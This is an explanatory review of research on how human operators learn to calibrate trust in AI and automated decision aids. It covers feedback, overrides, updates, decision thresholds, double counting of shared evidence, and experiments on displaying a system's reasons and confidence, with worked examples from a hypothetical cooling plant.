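People quickly learned to correct for an AI that overstated or understated its confidence. They had much more trouble when the confidence was reversed, so that the AI was more likely to be wrong when it reported high confidence. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 cases. This group learned to ignore the AI's stated confidence but not to treat high confidence as a sign of error. The experiment made learning unusually easy, with one clue, instant feedback and signals so clear that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time.

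Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short equation. Let L(*p*) be the log-odds of a probability, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Then

L(perceived chance that the AI is right) = *b* + *w* × L(stated confidence)

where *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each case, the person compares the result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with the chance he had expected, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise. The change in *w* also depends on L(stated confidence), so a mistake made at 90% confidence teaches him more about what confidence is worth than one made at 60%.

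Participants started with average values of *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they treated a stated confidence of 80% as about 83%. If such a recommendation turns out wrong and the person learns at a rate of 0.18 (an illustrative value), *b* falls to 0.45 and *w* to 0.48, and the person treats the next stated 80% as about 75%.

A learner of this kind gives recent results more weight than old ones, whereas the Bayesian tally counts them all equally. The simplest version is a running average that moves a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the way towards each new result. If the operator's estimate is 89% after 100 cases, one more failure lowers the running average to 80% but the tally only to 88%. The running average overreacts to a stray mistake, but it adjusts faster when reliability changes. Suppose instead that a sensor fails after those 100 cases and the software's real success rate drops to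 50%. After 20 more cases with ten right, the tally is still 83%, while the running average has fallen to about 55%.

In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) changed the reliability of an automated aid without warning. Students classified ships with its help, saw the correct answer each time and estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next ship. In one experiment, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The students' estimates lagged behind the true rate and depended heavily on the latest result. A period of low reliability also lowered their later estimates. The pattern fits a person who keeps a slow and a fast running average and switches to the fast one when the two differ widely. Individuals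 varied a lot, however, and some barely changed their estimates.

These models assume that the learner already knows which cases belong together. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) describe how memory could sort cases. Their computer model stores the situation, choice and outcome of each experience. It predicts the outcome of a new case by blending the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar to the new one. They based the model on a search task in which people chose between an instant aid that was right 70% of the time and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the aid's reliability was comparable to the ratings people gave.

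If memory works like this, the display affects what an operator learns, because what he notices determines which past cases seem similar. On an afternoon when a pump is shut, he will recall other afternoons with a shut pump only if something shows him that the pump is shut. Otherwise he recalls a mixture of all hot afternoons, which amounts to the single tally of 89%.

### When the operator never learns the answer

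Operators can learn where the system is reliable only if they find out whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't find out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before giving a final answer. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the early conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%.

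The researchers chose questions on which people do no better than guessing, and operators usually know their own plant well enough to do better than that. But operators are most likely to want advice on the questions they can't check.

When people can't check the true answer, they may judge a system by how often it agrees with them, but agreement is a weak measure of reliability. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and his errors are unrelated to the system's. A system that guesses at random would agree with him in 50% of cases and a perfect system in 70%, so a 50-point difference in accuracy produces only a 20-point difference in agreement. That difference shrinks further if his own skill fades.

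In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked participants to judge whether an image contained slightly more blue or orange squares. Participants then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten images but received no feedback on the correct answers.

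Among the 80 people in the analysis, reported trust stayed flat in both groups, but behaviour shifted slightly. When people disagreed with the aid, the rate at which they switched to its answer rose by about two percentage points per block in the group whose aid was improving and fell by about three in the other. The difference between these trends was clear, although neither was clear on its own. Final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability, but this is weak evidence of learning, because people who switch at a constant rate also gain from a better aid. Holland and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which trust fell even in the group whose aid was improving.

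*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, one of which found the reverse mismatch: people's trust declined more than their reliance after the AI made errors. Few of the six measured how behaviour changed after an error.

Delay also makes it hard to trace a result to one decision. If the operator leaves the second chiller off at 14:00, the water may not become too warm until 16:00. By then he has acted on several other recommendations and the weather has changed. But he can check the list of inputs without waiting for an outcome.

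### Overrides and early failures

Overriding a recommendation can also hide whether it was right. In the assembly-line game, overriding Marvin paid nothing whether or not Marvin had been right, so players couldn't tell from the payment whether the override had been necessary. The same thing happens in a plant. Suppose the software recommends leaving the second chiller off, but the operator starts it anyway and the water stays cold. It might have stayed cold with one chiller, so he may feel that he prevented a problem when he has learned nothing about the software. Accepting advice can be just as uninformative. If he starts the second chiller because the software recommends it, he still doesn't find out whether one would have been enough.

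Distrust is harder to correct than excessive trust when operators can't find out whether the recommendations they overrode were right. Suppose the plant adds a new function that is right 90% of the time. One operator in ten will see it fail on first use, and by the formula above, his estimate of its reliability drops to 33%. If he then overrides it every time and never learns what would have happened, his estimate stays at 33%. An operator who trusts the function too much keeps accepting its recommendations and eventually sees some of them fail.

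Experiments suggest that a system's early failures have a lasting effect on how people use it, but not all of them isolate that effect. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting simulated security alerts with an AI's help. They report that participants who met misleading advice early on kept checking and overriding the AI after it improved, while those who saw a run of early successes came to accept its advice almost automatically. But all participants received the same alerts in the same order, so the difference between the two groups must come at least partly from the people themselves, for example from how many of them noticed the early errors. The ship experiments are better evidence of a lasting effect, because the researchers controlled when the aid became unreliable.

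### When the system changes

An operator's knowledge can also go out of date. A system can become less reliable, for instance when its sensors drift, without any sign on the screen. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses data from 60 people who worked with an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. People reported a failure more often when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer. They were less likely to report a small loss if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75%.

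Statistically, a five-point loss in accuracy should be easier to spot in the better aid, because its error count varies less by chance. Over 100 cases, the loss raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15 for the better aid and from 25 to 30 for the worse one. People may instead react to the total number of errors they see, which stays low when a good aid gets slightly worse.

An update that makes a system more accurate can also do harm. Suppose an update to the cooling software cuts its errors from 20 to 15 in every 100 cases. If it only corrects five old errors, the operator can still safely trust the software wherever he has learned to. But it might instead correct 12 old errors and introduce seven new ones. He will then accept the seven new errors, because the software used to be right in those cases, and he may keep overriding it in the 12 cases it now gets right. Researchers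 measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of previously correct cases that stay correct, which here is 73 out of 80, or 91%.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this with the same kind of game. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced a program that was 80% accurate with one that was 85% accurate. The joint performance of worker and program improved when the update was compatible and fell when it introduced new errors, even though both updates were more accurate than the original program. Performance later settled again, so workers did relearn, but in a plant they would relearn on real equipment.

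### Training on weak regions

Operators can avoid some of this slow learning if someone tells them at the start where the system errs. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers, who discover many of a system's weaknesses during testing, write *behaviour descriptions*, short accounts of how well the system performs on particular groups of cases. In the Bayesian model, such a description replaces experience. If the cooling plant's operator learns on his first day that the software was right in 12 of 30 earlier cases with a shut pump, his estimate starts at 13/32, or 41%. If unusual conditions make up a tenth of cases, he would need about 300 recommendations to collect that much evidence himself.

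Training doesn't always teach people where an AI is reliable. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) builds on an earlier training procedure in which participants described, in their own words, the regions where an AI did much worse or much better than people. The researchers had built the AI and knew where these regions were, so they could check the descriptions. Only 50% of participants described the regions accurately. The later version automates the writing of the descriptions, so trainees no longer have to work out the pattern themselves.

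Developers can describe the system's reliability only for groups of cases they can identify in their data. In the cooling plant, the software has no record of which pumps were shut, so a test on its stored cases would mix the days when pumps were shut with all the others. To find out that the system is less reliable on those days, someone would first have to match its recommendations with the technicians' maintenance log.

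## How an operator decides to accept or override one recommendation

An operator who knows roughly how reliable the system is in different conditions still has to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. Usually this takes a decision only when the recommendation differs from his own judgement. He then has to estimate how likely he and the system each are to be right in that case.

### When both errors cost the same

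If accepting a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the operator should follow the recommendation or his own judgement, whichever is more likely to be right in that case. In the invented cooling plant, he should accept the software's recommendations in ordinary cases, because it is right 95% of the time and he is right 80% of the time. He should override them in unusual cases, where the software is right 40% of the time and he is right 85% of the time.

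The gap widens when the two disagree. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, such as whether to start the second chiller, and the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's. In ordinary conditions, the software is right and the operator wrong in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse happens in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). The software is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. In unusual conditions, it is right in only 11%.

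Often the operator isn't sure whether conditions are normal or unusual. If *q* is the chance that they are unusual, the software will be right with probability 0.95 − 0.55*q* and the operator with probability 0.80 + 0.05*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 25%. So if, before he looks at the recommendation, he puts the chance of something unusual, such as a shut pump, above one in four, he should go with his own judgement, even if he still thinks it unlikely.

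### When one error costs more

Starting the second chiller needlessly might waste €50 of electricity, while leaving it off when the buildings need it might spoil €450 of laboratory work. If *p* is the probability that the buildings need it, starting it has an expected cost of €50 × (1 − *p*) and leaving it off has an expected cost of €450 × *p*. In general, the operator should act when

*p* > cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

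Here the threshold is 50/500, or 10%. He should accept a recommendation to start the chiller even if he thinks there is only a 15% chance the buildings need it. He should reject a recommendation to leave it off unless he is at least 90% sure it is right. Suppose he gets 100 recommendations to leave the chiller off, each with an 85% chance of being right. Accepting them all costs about €6,750. Overriding them all costs about €4,250, even though about 85 of the overrides are wrong.

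In an expected-value calculation, the choice between automation and manual control depends only on the difference between their payoffs. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) gives an example in which relying on automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the fault affects manual control. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. The wrong choice leaves the operator 700 points worse off in either case, so the break-even point is 50%, even though automation has larger possible gains and losses. Gao and Lee add that expected-value calculations can guide designers but don't describe how people choose.

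### Trust against self-confidence

Much of the evidence on how people choose comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray used in the early 1990s. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a 1992 experiment with this simulation, in which participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

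Operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in their own manual control. Lee (1992), in the doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, asked participants about both. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched participants' general attitudes to automation. Habit probably explains some of the fit, since Gao and Lee note in their summary of Lee and Moray's 1994 article that use of automation also depended on its previous use.

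Participants seldom engaged the automation for only part of a trial. They tended towards full automatic control when trust exceeded self-confidence and full manual control when it didn't. Gao and Lee reproduced this pattern in a simulation and fitted a steep S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of using automation = 100% / (1 + e^(−5.13(*x* + 0.09)))

where *x* is trust minus self-confidence. When the two are equal, the chance is 61%. If trust is ahead by 0.5, on a scale where full capability is 1, the chance rises to 95%. If it is behind by 0.5, the chance falls to 11%. A small change in either belief near the crossing point can therefore reverse what an operator does, while the same change further out makes almost no difference.

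People also stick with what they are doing. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult. The rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. But operators did take over when faults disabled the automation. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain the difference.

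Not all operators prefer manual control. The 24 people whose data Gao and Lee modelled leaned towards automation, perhaps because every trial started in automatic mode. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated a related pasteuriser study with undergraduates, who used automatic control more than manual, unlike the original operators. In Gao and Lee's model, operators keep their current mode until the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold, which fits a preference for either mode.

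Operators seem to decide by comparing their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, but either belief can be wrong. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information rather than because they underrated the AI. A display that only tries to raise trust in the system would not correct this overconfidence, but a record of how the operator's past overrides turned out might.

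The pasteurisation experiments also concern a choice of mode, not a single recommendation. Railway signallers who work with automatic route setting rarely switch it off, generally only during extreme disruption, but Balfe and colleagues report that they often step in to force or prevent a particular decision. General trust and self-confidence can't explain why a signaller steps in for one train and not the next, so something about the particular case has to matter.

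### Adding contextual knowledge

The operator may know an important fact that the system doesn't, as with the professor's broken leg. Odds are the easiest way to see how such a fact should affect the decision. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the recommended action is right than if it is wrong. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once you know whether the action is right, knowing one piece doesn't help you predict another.

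Suppose that on a certain kind of afternoon the buildings need the second chiller half the time, so the odds are even. A sensor shows that the water returning from the buildings is warm. This reading is four times as common when the buildings need the chiller as when they don't, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favour. The software uses the same reading and recommends starting the chiller, with a stated confidence of 80%.

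The operator also knows that a large conference has been cancelled. Such cancellations are six times as common on days when one chiller is enough, so this is 6 to 1 evidence against needing a second. The correct odds that he needs it are 1 × 4 × 1/6 = 0.67, a probability of 40%. If both errors cost the same, he should override the recommendation. With costs of €50 and €450, he should start the second chiller, because 40% is well above the 10% threshold.

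### Counting the same evidence twice

The operator can easily get this wrong, even if he judges each piece of evidence correctly. Suppose he reads the sensor, remembers the conference and arrives at 40%. Then he sees that the software is 80% confident that he should start the chiller. He mistakes this for a second opinion worth 4 to 1, so he multiplies his odds again.

| Evidence | Correct factor | Factor when counting twice |
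|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor reading | 4 | 4 |
| Cancelled conference | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Recommendation | 1 | 4 |
| Final odds | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Probability that the buildings need the chiller | 40% | 73% |

He now accepts a recommendation that he should override. The software's advice only restates the sensor reading, so it should not have influenced him. He treated the two as independent sources even though they share evidence, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*.

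A list of the system's inputs can keep the operator from counting the same evidence twice. If the return-water temperature is the only input listed, he can see that he has already counted it. If the list shows a different sensor that he hasn't looked at, and its reading is independent of the first, then the recommendation is new evidence, 73% is correct and he should accept. The stated confidence is 80% in both cases, so he can't use it to tell them apart.

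Most real systems use some inputs that the operator has seen and some that he hasn't. Suppose the software also uses a humidity forecast that he hasn't read and that favours starting the chiller 2 to 1. The software's odds are then 8 to 1. The operator doesn't need to work out how much of that is new to him, which would be hard. He can start from the system's odds and multiply only by the evidence missing from its list of inputs, which here is the cancelled conference. This gives 8 × 1/6 = 1.33, or 57%, so he should accept if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The shortcut assumes that the system has weighed its own inputs properly and that none of them already reflects the cancellation.

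Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, which reports two errors among radiologists with AI assistance. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they did not account for the correlation between the two. The first error can partly offset the second. A radiologist who discounts the AI loses some of its value when it provides new information, but she is also slightly protected from counting the same evidence twice when its output and her own judgment are based on the same shadow on the same X-ray. Encouraging her to give the AI more weight in every case would help when its information is new and hurt when it is not.

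### What advice is worth to a particular operator

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put these ideas into a general model. They split the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit = value of the system's additional information − loss from using it badly

Advice affects an operator's expected loss in two ways. The first is how much the loss would fall if an ideal reasoner added the system's information to what the operator already knows. The second is how much the loss rises, on average, because the operator's actual decision differs from the ideal one. When the second is larger, the operator would do better without the advice, even though it contains true information.

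In the model, the *overlap coefficient* is the fraction of the system's evidence that the operator already has. In a simple case, an operator estimates a temperature by averaging four equally good thermometers, and the system averages two. The operator knows how precise each average is but treats them as independent. If one thermometer has an average squared error of 1, and neither the operator nor the system has other information about the temperature, the operator's own estimate has an error of 0.25. The model then gives the following results.

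| Thermometers the system uses | Overlap | Value of additional information | Loss from double counting | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two he hasn't read | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | +0.083 |
| One he has read and one he hasn't | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.022 | +0.028 |
| Two he has read | 1 | 0 | 0.028 | −0.028 |

In the last row, the system's advice adds no new information, and his estimate gets worse because he now counts two of his four thermometers twice. In the middle row he makes the same kind of mistake, but his estimate still improves because the one new thermometer helps more than the double counting hurts. Correlation neglect is therefore not a sufficient reason to withhold advice.

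A system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. In the model, even an operator who uses advice perfectly gains less from it when the overlap is larger or when he is more expert. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as a system improves, as long as the system draws on the same information. Letting it read more of the plant's existing logs would raise accuracy without changing the overlap much, whereas adding a sensor on the pump valves could change the overlap. Amin and colleagues also use the model to predict when full autonomy would do better than advice.

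Advice can also be more informative when combined with the operator's own assessment than it is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI uses exactly the same evidence as the doctor and always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will overestimate it by a factor of almost 13.

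Unlike a real operator, the model's operator knows exactly how precise he and the system are, and his only error is to treat their judgments as independent. The radiologists made at least one other error, so the figures in the thermometer table illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the harm it does in a clinic or a plant.

### The same weight for every recommendation

When a recommendation is a number, such as a forecast, the operator can also settle somewhere between the system's figure and his own. As Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people tend to do this with a constant weight:

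final forecast = *w* × algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × own forecast

A fixed *w* can look sensible on average but be wrong for individual decisions, because it stays the same whether or not the person knows something important that the algorithm doesn't. Suppose a shop manager always uses a weight of one half. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, but she knows that a festival is coming and correctly expects 140. She settles on 120, which is too close to the algorithm's forecast. The algorithm also predicts sales of 100 raincoats, and she has only a vague feeling that 70 is about right. She settles on 85, when she should have kept the forecast of 100.

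In the first of three experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. This behavior would make sense if they were comparing their general trust in the system with their general confidence in themselves, without considering what was different about each case.

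In the second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used made them better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, even when its workings remained a black box. Their error fell by 25%. This suggests that people can benefit from a list of inputs without an explanation of how the system combines them.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging by having them use only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction. This cut the error by 34%. Reversing an increase of 20% to 61% would take a cut of 17% to 38%, so both remedies look large relative to the problem, although figures from separate experiments may not be strictly comparable.

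The instruction in the third experiment matches the shortcut in the chiller example, where the operator started from the system's odds and adjusted only for the cancelled conference. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect it to work. People's forecasts contain random error, and a complete forecast includes error from every part of the problem, even the parts the algorithm handles better. The article proves, in simplified models, that asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks gives more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. Asked this way, the manager would answer "plus 40" for umbrellas and "zero" for raincoats.

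An operator who can only accept or override a recommendation can't choose a figure between his own and the system's. For him, constant weighting would mean following the system about equally often whether or not he has information it lacks. The remedy may carry over, since he too can ask which relevant facts are missing from the list and whether they are strong enough to reverse the recommendation. But forecasting demand for 20 products is a calm task with a clear boundary between the algorithm's information and the participant's. In a control room, the operator first has to remember the missing fact, such as a cancelled conference, at the right moment.

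## Whether showing reasons helps operators tell good advice from bad

In studies that count responses to right and wrong advice separately, people who see more of a system's reasoning usually accept more of the right advice but seldom reject more of the wrong advice. Showing reasons should help operators do both, but experiments often report only overall accuracy, which can rise even if operators improve at just one.

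### Measuring discrimination and agreement

The *hit rate* is the share of right recommendations that an operator accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. An operator can score perfectly on the first by accepting everything or on the second by rejecting everything, so neither rate means much alone.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, assumes that each recommendation looks more or less convincing to the operator, that right ones look more convincing on average, and that the operator accepts everything above some cutoff. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how much more convincing right recommendations look than wrong ones, on average. *Bias*, written *c*, describes where the operator puts the cutoff.

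d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An operator with a d′ of 0 can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means the operator leans towards agreeing. The following two invented operators have the same sensitivity (d′) but different biases (*c*).

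| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | *c* | Accuracy if 75% of advice is right | Accuracy if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Second operator | 93% | 69% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 87% | 81% |

The second operator's readiness to agree pays off when most of the advice is right. If both kinds of error cost the same and a share *r* of the advice is right, the bias that gives the most correct decisions is

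best *c* = ln((1 − *r*)/*r*) / d′

This is negative whenever the system is right more than half the time, so a bias towards agreeing is not in itself a mistake.

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical cooling plant can only accept or reject each recommendation, and that he accepts all of them in ordinary conditions and rejects all of them in unusual ones. He then accepts 855 of the 895 right recommendations and rejects 60 of the 105 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. He can do this without reading any explanations, as long as he knows which conditions are unusual.

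### Two hundred missions with and without reasons

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used the task described earlier, in which a program recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with the sparse display and 100 with the full one, with half starting on the sparse display. They had 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the program had been right. The program recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed or miscalculated a factor visible on the map.

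| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

The detailed results and the statistical tests both show that acceptance rose, although one summary table in the article appears to swap the two acceptance rates. The rejection rate did not change significantly. Students also decided about a second faster with the full display, found the work slightly easier and reported more trust in the program, even though it was equally reliable in both conditions.

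The students became better at telling right advice from wrong (their sensitivity rose), but they also became more willing to agree, so the rate at which they rejected wrong advice stayed the same. The average rates imply that if they had kept their earlier bias, they would have accepted about 89% of the right advice and rejected about 77% of the wrong advice.

Overall accuracy follows from the two rates and the program's reliability:

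sparse display: 0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 72% = 82.5%

full display: 0.75 × 91% + 0.25 × 73% = 86.5%

The full display therefore produced four more correct choices per 100 missions, nearly all of them from accepting right advice. The shift towards agreeing was reasonable in this experiment if both errors were equally serious, although Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. The formula for the best bias gives −0.61 for the sparse display and −0.51 for the full one, so the students would have been more accurate if they had agreed more often. If accepting wrong advice is three times as serious as rejecting right advice, the best bias at this reliability is zero, and the shift would be in the wrong direction.

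Both figures are well above the 75% that full autonomy would have achieved. The comparison with manual control is less certain. In 20 practice missions without the program, before the main task, the students chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. Compared with that, the program gave them no benefit with the sparse display and about 3.5 percentage points with the full display. But the students were beginners during those practice missions and then completed 200 more missions with feedback, so some of the display's apparent benefit could come from practice.

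### A better test of manual performance

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students each complete 60 missions with recommendations and a full block of 60 without, in an order that varied between students. A third of the students saw only the task information. The others also saw the program's calculations, in more or less detail, even when it gave no recommendation. The program was right 82.5% of the time.

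Students chose the right vehicle in 85% of missions without recommendations and 89% of missions with them. When they saw both a recommendation and the calculations, they reached 91%, significantly more than with a recommendation alone. Showing the calculations without a recommendation made no significant difference. On this evidence, students given advice with reasons did about eight points better than the program alone and about five or six points better than students without recommendations.

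Students in this study scored 86% in practice and 85% in the longer block without recommendations, so they did not improve much with experience. This also suggests that the practice missions in the 2024 experiment are a fairly good baseline, although the later experiment allowed 60 seconds per mission instead of 25.

The evidence that adding reasons to recommendations helps comes from a comparison the researchers planned in advance. Their broader test found no overall effect of the extra information on accuracy, and no clear sign that its effect depended on whether students got a recommendation. The students who saw the calculations also had to report after every mission whether there was an error in them, and they were right about 93% of the time. Operators who aren't asked to look for errors may not check as carefully.

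### When the system is usually right

A reliable system gives its operator less practice at finding errors and less reason to look for them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fuller display makes up for this. They divided 193 people into four groups. The program advising each group was reliable on either 65% or 90% of the 120 missions, and the display showed either its final scores alone or the scores and the steps behind them. They counted the program as reliable on a mission only if both the recommendation and the information behind it were right.

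Seeing the program's steps seems to have reduced underreliance on the less reliable program by helping people recognise its good advice. Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the 65% program correctly accepted its advice less often than those with the 90% program. This difference disappeared among people who also saw the steps. An acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the program's information was accurate.

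Showing the program's steps did not protect participants against overreliance. When they could see the steps, participants rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the program that was 65% reliable, but only 65% of those from the program that was 90% reliable. When they saw only the final scores, they rejected 67% of the more reliable program's wrong recommendations. The gap between 76% and 65% is less certain than the finding about acceptance, because the broader test for an interaction between reliability and display was not significant and each person who used the more reliable program saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

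Trust, on the other hand, depended on reliability. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust at 3.14 for the 90% reliable program and 2.30 for the 65% reliable one, and the display made no significant difference to trust. The researchers had told them at the start whether their program was "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", without giving the exact figure, and feedback after each mission let them see how reliable it was. This was enough for them to form a sensible general level of trust, but not to judge whether a particular recommendation was wrong.

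### Stated confidence shifts the cutoff

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw the program's confidence ratings. The program labeled half of its recommendations "highly confident", of which 90% were right, and the other half "somewhat confident", of which 60% were right. The researchers explained these percentages to the students in advance.

The confidence signal brought no overall improvement. When the program was highly confident, students accepted 91% of the right advice and rejected 64% of the wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. They were sensibly less willing to accept advice when confidence was lower, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about the same at both levels. The shift was the same with both displays. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped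 that low confidence would make the full display more useful by prompting students to examine the reasons more closely, but they found no evidence of this.

Showing confidence helped more in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft using advice from an automated aid. Those who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less inclined to accept wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and only 25% of low-confidence ones, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. That rule fails when low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, because most of the advice it rejects is right.

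### Reasons on request

People may ignore reasons they did not ask for, which could explain the poor rejection rates. In their 2025 study of self-selected transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues let students decide for each mission whether to see the full display. The two experiments had 73 and 88 students, and the program was right 80% of the time. The full display took no extra time to load, but students chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. A fifth of them never chose it.

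In the first experiment, students who asked for the system's reasons rated the missions on which they did so at an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others, so their choices seem sensible. Raising the financial penalty for a mistake made no significant difference. Students were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when the researchers chose it for them. This doesn't prove that asking for reasons is useless, since people asked for them mostly on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

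In the first experiment, imposing the full display also made students agree more without clearly improving their judgement. They accepted 92% of the right advice, against 88% with the sparse display. Their bias towards agreeing grew from −0.30 to −0.48, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The higher acceptance of right advice would therefore be misleading if taken alone as evidence that the display worked.

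Because these results were weaker than earlier ones, the researchers pooled six of their experiments with the vehicle task. On average, operators with the full display accepted right advice more often, were better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity), responded faster and trusted the system more. They did not reject wrong advice significantly more often, and they were more biased towards agreeing. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from one group of researchers, one kind of task and mostly students. According to the 2024 article, another vehicle experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, found that more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity.

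### Pilots and other professionals

Professionals may use a system's reasons better than students do, because they know the task well enough to judge them. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues) describes a NASA test in which 12 airline pilots, 11 of them with more than 10,000 hours of flying experience, acted as ground dispatchers. In each of six scenarios, they had to find a new airport for six aircraft under time pressure, with recommendations from a flight-planning system. The system showed the recommendation alone, with the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, or with both that chance and the reasons behind it.

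Pilots trusted the planner more and checked its recommendations less as it showed them more information. They looked up the weather reports or airport charts behind a recommendation in 62% to 65% of cases when they saw only the recommendation, and in 28% to 44% when they also saw the chance of landing, with or without the reasons. For aircraft with a safe option, the share of cases in which pilots looked at other airports fell from 74% to about 38%. When the planner gave a poor chance of landing, they kept searching for alternatives about three-quarters of the time.

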